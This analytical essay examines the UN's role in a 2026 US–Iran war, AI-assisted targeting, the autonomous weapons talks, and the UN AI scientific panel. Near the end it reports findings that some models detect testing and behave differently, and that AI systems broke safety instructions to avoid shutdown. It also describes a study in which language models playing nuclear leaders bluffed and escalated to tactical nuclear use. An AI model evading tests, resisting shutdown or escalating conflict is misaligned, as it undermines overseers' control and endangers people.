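The IAEA had more success at establishing facts until the bombing of Iran's nuclear facilities. On 12 June 2025 its governing board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day. The agency estimated that Iran then had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. After the strikes Iran let inspectors into undamaged facilities but kept them out of the bombed ones, so the inspectors could no longer confirm where all the uranium was.

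*UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026) reported that the agency referred Iran to the Council in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years. Fu told the Council in October that the American and Israeli strikes on safeguarded sites were the direct cause of the loss of access. France had complained on the first day of the war that Iran was already reducing its cooperation with the agency. The two points are compatible, because Iran was already becoming harder to inspect and the bombing made inspection much harder.

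No other institution could have produced an account of Iran's uranium that so many governments would accept. But it did not prevent a war. Israel attacked a day after the board's finding, which fits the worry, raised by the American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s, that good information about a rival's progress can strengthen the case for striking first. Israel's ambassador told the Council in February 2026 that his country had acted to stop an existential threat "before it became irreversible", which is close to Fearon's description of a preventive motive.

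### Was the UN totally irrelevant?

Mohammed Ayoob's *The United Nations Has Reached a New Height of Irrelevance* (2026), published in The National Interest in the week of the April ceasefire, makes the boldest case against the UN. Ayoob, an emeritus professor of international relations at Michigan State University, argues that the war exposed the UN's "total irrelevance to questions of war and peace". In his account, nobody meaningfully consulted the UN, it neither authorised nor restrained the attack, and it had no part in the ceasefire. He argues that governments used it only to explain decisions they had already made.

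Ayoob acknowledges that the UN has failed before, but thinks its failure has now become normal. In 2003 the United States sought the Council's approval to invade Iraq, failed to get it, invaded anyway and suffered no institutional consequences. In 2026, he writes, it made no serious effort to get approval. Over time, governments also broadened self-defence to cover distant threats and proxy forces, and learned from humanitarian interventions such as the one in Kosovo that a good cause could override the rules. Ayoob expects decisions by small coalitions to keep replacing collective ones, which would make governments quicker to use force and more eager to get nuclear weapons.

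Much of this is right. The Council had no visible effect on the decision to attack, and Pakistan did what a stronger Secretary-General might have tried to do. The legal explanations were also poor. An analysis by Just Security, a website on law and security, finds that American officials gave different justifications, and that the White House's report to Congress on 2 March did not mention an imminent attack, though Trump had spoken of "imminent threats". It describes an emerging consensus among scholars that the strikes were unlawful, and a fairly forgiving reaction from many Western governments. In 2026 France, which had threatened to veto the Iraq war in 2003, asked for the first emergency meeting but directed most of its criticism at Iran. This change is better evidence for Ayoob's "normalization" than anything the United States did.

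His history is less convincing. NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia came four years before his turning point, so American behaviour has not simply deteriorated step by step. The word "total" is also hard to defend, because a draft resolution went through six revisions, more effort than an irrelevant body would warrant. Fu defended China's veto in April by saying that Council resolutions must not provide "a veneer of legitimacy" for unauthorised military operations (United Nations' *UN / STRAIT OF HORMUZ VETO*). That argument makes sense only if the Council's approval still matters. Iran apparently values that approval too. A former Pakistani ambassador to the UN wrote in Dawn's *Is the UN irrelevant?* (2026) that Tehran wanted the Council to endorse any peace agreement.

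Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury*, named after the American campaign, calls reports of the death of international law greatly exaggerated. Ayoob could accept that governments still talk about law constantly, since he complains that they use it to justify force and never to limit it. There is a little evidence that law does sometimes limit force. France made Bahrain's draft more restrictive, and several American allies refused to help reopen the strait by force. But these allies may have wanted to stay out of an unpopular war, whatever the Council said.

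The UN's humanitarian work is weaker evidence of its usefulness than one might expect. The UN tried to set up a humanitarian corridor through the Strait of Hormuz, where traffic had fallen by more than 90% (United Nations, 2026), but the attempt alone is a modest achievement. NCUSAR's *The Role of International Order in Ending the U.S.-Iran War* (2026) suggests that multilateral organisations help to keep their members' positions on the war consistent, but the shifting American explanations count against this.

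The UN was irrelevant, as Ayoob claims, to restraining the United States and arranging the ceasefire, but it still mattered to inspection. Governments also fought hard over its approval, even though they did not wait for it.

### Ukraine and Venezuela

Russia vetoed a Council resolution against its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The General Assembly then demanded that Russia withdraw, and in April it removed Russia from the Human Rights Council. The Week's *The irrelevance of the United Nations* observed that month that neither decision had had much effect on the news or the war. Russia still claimed self-defence in a formal notice to the Council.

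The UN did more for people outside the battlefield in the Ukraine war than it has in the Iran war. In July 2022 Guterres and Turkey brokered an agreement that let Ukraine export grain through the Black Sea, and about 33 million tonnes left its ports before Russia pulled out a year later. The IAEA stationed inspectors at the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Both arrangements needed Russia's consent, and Russia gave it because it got something in return or at least lost little. The UN can therefore be useful in a permanent member's war even though it cannot stop the war.

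In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him to New York to face drug charges. Kang (2026) reports in *UN At A Crossroads* that most speakers at the Security Council condemned the operation while Maduro appeared in a court five kilometres away. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, replied by asking what kind of organisation would treat an "illegitimate narco-terrorist" like an elected president. Kang concludes that the veto must be abolished. Even without the veto, however, the Council would have needed someone willing to force the United States to return Maduro.

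The operation closely resembled the Cold War invasion of Panama in December 1989, after which the United States flew the country's ruler, Manuel Noriega, to Florida to face drug charges. The United States, Britain and France vetoed a resolution condemning the invasion. The Soviet Union had likewise invaded Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan without losing its seat or its veto. In this respect, the 2020s look more like a return to the UN's first four decades than a new low.

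The United States bombed Iran in June 2025, seized Maduro in January 2026 and attacked Iran again in February, each time without the Security Council's authorisation. Nine months is too short to establish a trend, but three unauthorised uses of force in that time are what one would expect if the United States were becoming more indifferent to the Council.

### What a healthier Council could have done

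Even a healthier Council could not have ordered the United States to stop, because the United States could have vetoed the order. The Council could have helped only at an earlier or later stage. It had helped earlier, in 2015, when the permanent members jointly negotiated a nuclear deal with Iran and inspectors checked Iran's compliance. That deal failed because a new American president left an agreement his predecessor had made, not because the Council was deadlocked. Changing the Council's voting rules would not stop a president from abandoning a predecessor's commitments.

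The Council might have been more useful after the fighting started. The Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s provides a precedent in the same waters. Both sides attacked tankers in the Gulf, and by 1988 the US Navy was fighting Iranian ships as well. In July 1987 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 598, which set terms for a ceasefire. Iran accepted them a year later, and several hundred UN observers went to monitor the truce. Exhaustion and battlefield defeats probably mattered more to Iran than the resolution did, and the Council had taken seven years to adopt it. But when Iran was ready to stop, it could accept terms from the Council rather than from its enemies, and the UN could supply monitors.

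In June 2026 the United States and Iran each accused the other of breaking their ceasefire after drones hit two ships in or near the strait. A senior UN official, Elizabeth Spehar, could only give the Council the facts "as we understand them". A united Council could have offered neutral observers at sea, who might have established who had done what. They would not have resolved the larger argument over who controls the strait, but they might have prevented some of the retaliation, which is the most that a better Council could plausibly have contributed.

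### AI-assisted targeting

The American military has confirmed that it used AI in the war, but few details are public. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said that they were using advanced AI tools to sort large amounts of data in seconds, and that people always made the final decision about what to strike. He did not say how many targets the tools had helped to find. The Washington Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that a military system called Maven, which used Anthropic's Claude model, had suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance. This account is plausible, but the military has not confirmed it.

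The claim that AI caused a particular disaster is even weaker. On the first day of the war, a strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed at least 175 people, according to Iranian health officials. Media reports suggested that American forces were responsible, and some critics suspected that AI had selected the target. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had attributed the strike to outdated target data. That finding does not show whether AI was involved, because people can make the same mistake without software, and software that draws on an old database will repeat it faster.

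The evidence from other wars has similar gaps. In 2024 +972 Magazine quoted unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a name. The Israeli military replied that the system was only a database for cross-checking intelligence. In Ukraine, manufacturers openly sell software that keeps a drone locked on to its target after jamming has cut the pilot's connection, which is closer to an autonomous weapon than Lavender is.

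Guterres said in April 2024 that he was deeply troubled by the reports about Gaza. The Security Council did not take up the question in resolution 2817. Iran accused the United States of war crimes at the Council's meetings on 28 February and in early July, but the UN's summaries of those meetings do not mention AI. An investigation would be difficult even if governments wanted one. Investigators can identify the weapon from fragments at a bomb site, but only the attacker's records show whether a person or a program proposed the target. A permanent member can veto any Security Council order to hand those records over.

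## UN talks on autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command

The arguments over AI targeting in Iran showed that outsiders can rarely prove after an attack whether a person or a machine chose the target. Many governments therefore want to agree on rules beforehand. Since 2014 they have concentrated on *autonomous weapons*, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. One example is a drone that circles over an area until it detects an air-defence radar and then dives into it.

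Governments hold talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. They meet at the UN in Geneva, but the Security Council has no say in what they decide.

### A veto for all 128 parties

The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In effect, each has the veto that the UN Charter gives to five governments in the Security Council.

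Experts met informally three times between 2014 and 2016. The parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). By 2019 the group had agreed on some basic principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. An attempt to go beyond these principles failed in December 2021. *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) lists the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel among the opponents of a ban.

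In 2023 the parties gave the group three years to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Supporters and opponents of a treaty could work on the same text because this wording left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group met for only ten days a year. The parties' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

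### What the draft would ban and what it would limit

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a single draft. It takes a *two-tier approach*, banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 version, prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Under the draft, states should restrict the other weapons' types of target, area, duration and number of attacks. People should also be able to switch a weapon off in time, and it should not be able to change its own mission significantly without human involvement.

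These rules would probably prohibit a swarm of drones that hunted for armed men across a city and could not be recalled. They would probably allow a ship's gun that fired automatically at incoming missiles, if the crew limited where and when it could fire.

The laws of war already forbid weapons that soldiers cannot aim at military targets, so the ban adds less than it appears to. The limits on time, area and targets would change more, because they would turn a general duty to take care into instructions an engineer could follow.

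The most difficult argument has been over the role of people. Many states and campaigners want the law to require *meaningful human control*. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) explain in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that this term implies a person constantly making analytical decisions. Other states say that how much human involvement the law requires depends on the situation. For example, a sailor defending a ship from missiles in the open sea may need to do less than a soldier using the same software in a town.

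Most states accepted the chair's compromise, "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but they disagreed about its legal status. Austria and Pakistan said existing law already requires such control, while the United States called it useful guidance that the law does not require. If the United States is right, a government that did without human control would not be breaking the law for that reason alone.

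The group adopted its final report in September 2026 after last-minute changes. The phrase became "control and human judgment", in which "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". According to a machine-generated transcript published by the United Nations, Greece said it preferred the old wording but could accept the new one because the text says elsewhere that people exercise the control. According to another transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control.

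The group also agreed for the first time on a description of the weapons it was discussing. The chair explained that whether the description covers a system depends on what the system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It therefore covers a weapon that chooses its own targets from a general class, such as tanks, even if its makers call it defensive. The chair's explanation suggests that the description may not cover a weapon sent against a particular formation that personnel have identified.

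A week later, delegates discussed the result at a preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced the removal of important paragraphs at the last minute. France listed subjects that still needed work, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission. These omissions are serious because a software update can change what a weapon does after lawyers have approved it. Governments now have an agreed description, some restatements of existing law and a set of precautions, none of it binding.

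### The review conference of November 2026

Before the November review conference, Ireland organised a coalition of 50 states that supported a treaty, including France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico. The coalition proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, almost as many as the UN expert group had held in three years, and a draft protocol by the end of that year (Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), summarising the Guardian). During the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement.

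Russia delayed the opening with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Delegates weakened the mandate later in the week, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the wording changes the article reports are specific and consistent with the published outcome.

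| Stage | What the draft mandate proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly restating existing law |
| Overnight | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| About 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

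Russia reportedly rejected any form of the word "negotiate". The parties agreed to spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument by consensus, and to decide afterwards whether it will be binding (JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026)).

The Russian delegation had said in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. It also argued that autonomous weapons could make it easier to comply with the laws of war. This last point has some merit, since a weapon that can distinguish a tank from a bus may kill fewer civilians than unguided artillery, though this is more an argument for regulating such weapons than for leaving them unregulated.

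The United States wanted voluntary norms. In September its delegation praised the group's report, then asked for several more years of work, with subgroups on legal and technical questions. India also wanted to continue deliberating and warned against stigmatising new technology. Turkey said the work should not lead to a binding agreement.

China's position is harder to classify. In September it said it supported the continued development of rules within the convention, and since 2018 it has said it favours a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. But it has defined these weapons very narrowly, for example by including only those that nobody can stop once they have started, so the ban would cover few weapons that any army wants.

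António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for new international law in October 2023, and Guterres asked states "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument", as Stop Killer Robots reported. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) says his goal was only to start negotiations by 2026. States met neither goal. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the outcome a "significant achievement". The group must now write an instrument and not only its elements, which is a small advance, but any party can still prevent that instrument from binding anyone.

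### Votes in the General Assembly

No state has a veto in the Assembly, so its votes show more clearly what governments want. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state, votes on drafts before the full Assembly does. The table combines figures from the UN, Stop Killer Robots, Bruun and colleagues, and Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025).

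| Subject | Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | First Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| Autonomous weapons | First Committee, 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| Autonomous weapons | First Committee, 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| Autonomous weapons | Full Assembly, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| Military AI in general | Full Assembly, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| AI in nuclear command | First Committee, 2025 | 115 | 8 | 44 |

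Support for the autonomous weapons resolutions seems to have held up since then. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives a similar total for what appears to be the 2026 vote.

The United States changed its position the most. It voted for the autonomous weapons resolution in 2024, but in 2025 it joined Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in voting against the next one. China abstained. Bruun and colleagues attribute the American change partly to the new administration. On the broader resolution about military AI, Klare quotes the American delegation's warning against "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution was much milder than that warning suggests, and its main practical step was to arrange three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026.

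Mexico and other states proposed the nuclear resolution. It concerns *nuclear command, control and communications*, the equipment and procedures that detect an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders to the forces. It asks states to study the dangers of using AI in these systems, and asks nuclear-armed states to ensure that people keep ultimate control over nuclear weapons. The full Assembly adopted it in December 2025 by 118 votes to 9. The United Nations lists France, Israel, North Korea and Russia among the opponents, and the United States had voted no in committee.

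These governments opposed it even though the United States, the United Kingdom and France said in 2022 that people would always control their nuclear weapons. American and Chinese leaders have since made similar statements together. The votes are therefore poor evidence that anyone plans to let a computer launch a missile, but they do suggest that nuclear powers don't want the Assembly to supervise how they keep that promise. The promise also doesn't limit how much leaders rely on AI. A president who has ten minutes to respond to an AI system's warning formally controls the decision but depends heavily on the machine.

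### How automation could cause escalation

Faster weapons leave leaders less time to decide. If one side's software can plan and launch an attack in minutes, the other side has a reason to automate its own response, or to let junior commanders act without asking. This can happen even if neither side wants a war, as long as each fears losing its forces while it deliberates.

Automated systems can also interact in ways that neither side planned. Suppose one navy programs its unmanned boats to move closer whenever a foreign ship switches on its targeting radar, and another navy programs its ships to switch on their targeting radar whenever an unmanned boat approaches. Each rule looks defensive, but together they could produce a confrontation in seconds. Neither navy could have tested for this, because each keeps its rules secret. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020)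 describes a war game, set in a future East Asian crisis, in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

The danger of false warnings predates AI. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be a malfunction, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. An AI system could make similar mistakes, and Klare notes that false or corrupted data could also "poison" it.

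Even an accurate warning system will mostly give false alarms if attacks are rare enough. A system that checks for an attack every hour and gives a false alarm once in every 100,000 checks will do so about once every 11 years. If the chance of an attack is one in 1,000 each year and the system never misses one, about 99% of its alarms will be false. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, about 90% of alarms would still be false, but most officers would never see one in their careers. They might then trust the system too much when it was wrong. The better system would still be safer overall, unless the danger from this extra trust outweighed the benefit of the tenfold fall in false alarms.

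Automation can also reduce the danger. Good software might combine satellite and radar data quickly enough to give leaders more time to think. Losing a drone puts less pressure on a government than losing a pilot does. In 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the expected deaths would have been disproportionate.

### A simulated nuclear crisis

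In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how AI models behave in a crisis. He had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it would do and separately chose its actual move, so it could bluff. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

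At least one model used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave in, even when it was losing badly. Threats led to escalation more often than compliance. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end, but much more aggressive in games with a known deadline. That result is worrying if AI leaves governments with less time to decide, though a deadline in a game also leaves no later turns in which restraint could bring a benefit.

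The study provides little evidence about how likely a real nuclear war is. Twenty-one games among three models is a small sample, and all the games used the same basic design, in which a long menu of nuclear options may have encouraged the models to use them. The models had nothing at stake, and their developers have since released newer ones. People did not play the same games, so the 95% figure doesn't show that the models are more reckless than human leaders. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had already compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed but differed significantly on particular actions.

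Both studies concern software that advises or replaces leaders, so they are stronger evidence for the Assembly's nuclear resolution than for a treaty on autonomous weapons. A rule that a person must approve each drone strike would not address the risk of software giving a president bad advice.

### Weak institutions or unwilling powers

The consensus rule is an obvious explanation for the lack of a treaty on autonomous weapons. Most governments at the November conference wanted to negotiate one, and under majority voting they would have begun. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) repeats the Guardian's observation that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. The parties adopted a protocol in 2003 on clearing unexploded munitions, but it doesn't restrict any weapon.

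However, the CCW agreed on a binding ban on blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had used them widely. The same consensus rule applied then, but the major powers were willing to accept a ban. The group's September 2026 report also shows that the CCW can produce text when Russia and the United States accept the content.

How these governments act when no rule constrains them is a better test. In February 2026, at a summit in Spain on the responsible military use of AI, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a declaration of shared principles (Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*). The declaration was not binding and no country could veto it, but the United States and China still declined to sign.

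The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the problem a "prisoner's dilemma", BTW Media reported. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would be better off if both held back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the other does. If he is right, weak institutions are much of the problem, because inspections and penalties could make restraint safe. But there is little sign that Washington or Moscow would choose restraint even if the other did. Russia says the weapons have humanitarian advantages. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, calling for "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". Neither government is asking for better verification, as they probably would if they believed they were in a prisoner's dilemma.

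American policy depends mainly on a Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons, though some need approval from senior officials. In June 2026 the US government ordered an update to the directive, and by early November the Pentagon had its own working group on autonomous weapons, Bot Mutiny reported. A strict directive could prevent some accidents, but it would do less to reassure rivals, because Washington can rewrite it at any time and they have no right to check whether American forces follow it.

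There is no treaty because the talks require consensus. Majority voting would solve that problem, but the military powers, given their attitude, would not join the resulting treaty.

### Lessons from landmines and cluster munitions

Governments have twice gone outside the CCW to make a treaty without the major military powers. In May 1996, CCW parties tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban them. That October, Canada invited governments to sign a ban on anti-personnel mines within 14 months, and 122 did so in December 1997. After CCW parties failed in 2006 to agree to negotiate on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, Norway took the same approach. Ninety-four states signed the resulting treaty in December 2008. The United States, Russia, China and India have joined neither treaty.

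Both treaties did some good without them. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013. The United States almost stopped using anti-personnel mines and pledged in 2014, and again in 2022, not to use them outside the Korean Peninsula.

But casualties rose again to more than 6,000 in 2024, after years of war in Syria, Myanmar and Ukraine. The United States gave Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia, which never joined and has laid mines across Ukraine. A treaty without the main military powers can change what most countries do in peacetime, but members may abandon it when they expect to fight a country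 that has not joined.

Autonomous weapons would be harder to ban than landmines. Landmines were cheap, crude and of limited value to rich armies, and photographs of injured children turned the public against them. Many armies now expect autonomous drones to be central to future wars, partly because jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot. A landmine ban is also easier to verify, because inspectors can look in a country's warehouses. A drone that needs its operator's permission to fire may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can remove that requirement overnight. Inspectors would need access to the software or to records of its use, which few armies would allow.

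Supporters could also take the text to the General Assembly. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. A determined majority can therefore get around a consensus rule without leaving the UN.

Many governments have been reluctant to move the talks on autonomous weapons out of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned against it in September, and South Korea stressed the need to keep all the major states involved. They have good reason, since the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have already agreed on a description of these weapons in the CCW. But Løvold argues that states serious about binding rules will now have to go elsewhere, and another two years of drafting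 will be hard to justify if Russia still won't negotiate in 2028.

A treaty made elsewhere would not bind Russia or the United States, but it could still matter if France, Germany and Italy joined, because all three make advanced weapons and fight alongside American forces. They could refuse to buy weapons that broke the treaty's rules or allow such weapons on their territory, which would give American manufacturers a commercial reason to build in human control. Russia would feel much less pressure because it sells few weapons to those countries.

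## The UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI

The talks on autonomous weapons cover only military uses of AI. For civilian AI, which includes the frontier models that companies sell to the public, UN members have created two bodies since 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments a place to discuss it, but neither can bind a state or a company. The UN could afford to set them up while it was cutting staff and sending peacekeepers home because both cost very little.

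### What the Assembly created

Governments promised to create the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that the General Assembly adopted in September 2024 as part of the Pact for the Future. The idea came from an expert group that António Guterres had convened in 2023. The Compact left the details open, and the Assembly settled them in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025.

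The UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report summarising existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and they may add shorter briefs. The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year alongside another UN conference, and its two co-chairs write a summary afterwards. Both bodies must keep to non-military AI, so the panel could not have examined the targeting software in the Iran war.

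The Assembly gave neither body a budget of its own. It asked Guterres to support them "within existing resources" and invited donations. The panel has thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the private Omidyar Network Fund for money or help in kind. Its members prepared their first report in one three-day meeting and more than 60 video calls. Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI modalities resolution count* calls predictable funding a precondition for trust in the panel. The UN can't currently promise that, though its finances improved slightly on 30 June 2026, when the Assembly agreed to relax, on a trial basis, the rule on unspent money that Guterres had complained about in January.

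### Choosing the experts

Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the bargaining in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have some say in how the panel ran and a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides agreed more easily on keeping out the big technology companies. They also wanted to limit the influence of the UN's own agencies, which compete for work on AI as donations shrink. But they couldn't agree on detailed procedures, so the resolution lacks rules for how the panel should review drafts or settle disagreements.

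More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel. Guterres recommended 40 of them, with no more than two from any country. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and Russia has one. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs.

The Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 members did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian expert, who it said had close links to Russian state institutions. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence",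 in line with Washington's rejection of global AI governance.

The United States had hardened its position since August 2025, when it let the resolution creating the panel pass without a vote, even though it demanded a vote on another resolution that same morning. Its vote against the panel the following February could not stop it, because the General Assembly, unlike the Security Council, gives the United States no veto.

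### What the panel found

The panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026 in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. Its best-known figures concern how few countries develop advanced AI.

| | Share of computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, 2025 | Notable AI models produced, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 59 |
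| China | 15% | 35 |
| Rest of the world | 10% | 13 |

UN News (2026) wrote that the United States "possesses" three-quarters of this computing power, but the panel's figure covers machines located there, whoever owns or rents them. It leaves out any that governments or companies have kept secret. China produced more than half as many notable models as the United States with a fifth as much computing power, so it is an imperfect guide to results. Still, all the other countries combined have only two-thirds as much computing power as China.

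Private companies produced 91% of the notable models. The panel found that these companies also design most of the safety tests for their own products, and that governments mainly see the results developers choose to share. Testing is getting harder because some models can detect when they are being tested and may behave differently. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have broken safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. The panel concluded that nobody has a reliable way to control highly autonomous systems.

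The panel also described what it calls an *evidence dilemma*. Governments need evidence before they act, but AI changes so quickly that solid evidence may arrive too late. For example, the length of software tasks that the best systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. The panel's data stopped in May, which Ressa told reporters already felt like a while ago.

Reporters asked several times what governments should do, but the co-chairs declined to answer. One reporter asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to test new models before release. Another pointed out that climate scientists had spent decades describing a problem without getting governments to solve it. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, one co-chair replied that if the panel recommended policies, "our work would become very politicized". The co-chairs also argued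 that avoiding recommendations makes the report usable in both Washington and Beijing.

Avoiding policy advice is a reasonable choice for a panel that has American, Chinese and Russian members and hopes to survive American opposition. But its members do give some advice. They describe a UN-based platform as a "promising option" for regular talks between governments and developers, and they suggest that a fund Guterres has proposed may help poorer countries. Both suggestions may be right, but they favour the UN, which created the panel.

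### How independent the panel is

A week after the report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden questioned the panel's independence in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They complain that the panel names its donors without giving amounts or conditions and hasn't published its members' financial interests. They also object that it criticises developers for testing their own products but relies heavily on evidence from developers. Their criticism is not a hostile attack, since they see no proof that anyone has captured the panel, and Dignum sat on the advisory group that recommended creating it.

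The United Nations' *FAQ* had already partly answered the critics. It states that members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, that the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work, and that the UN doesn't review or approve the findings. The last point addresses one of the critics' main worries, that governments might edit the text. Governments edit the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, line by line.

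It does not address the worry about industry. Oweke counts four members who work mainly for big American technology companies. CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* identifies one from Google DeepMind and one from Microsoft. Four out of 40 is not many, and a panel without anyone from industry would know less about frontier AI. But outsiders can't judge these members' conflicts of interest if only the UN sees their declarations. The resolution required candidates to declare their interests when they applied, so publishing the declarations would take almost no extra work.

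Tucker and colleagues also accuse the panel of smoothing over disagreements that its mandate requires it to document. Ressa's own account supports them. She said that when 40 scientists have to agree, "you build toward the center", and described the result as the minimum that everyone accepted. Oweke notes that the panel had about three months, while the IPCC takes six or seven years over each assessment. The panel's next report will be a fairer test of whether it can present disagreement openly.

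### The Geneva meeting

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, counted more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers (CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*). Some other accounts give higher figures. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

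Estonia's ambassador had hoped for "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the 1945 conference that produced the UN Charter, a binding treaty. The Geneva meeting produced only a summary by its co-chairs, two ambassadors. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs found "emerging convergence": AI has great promise as well as risks, countries have very unequal means of using it, governments must protect human rights and especially children, and nobody can govern AI alone. Hardly any government would object to these statements, so agreement on them means little.

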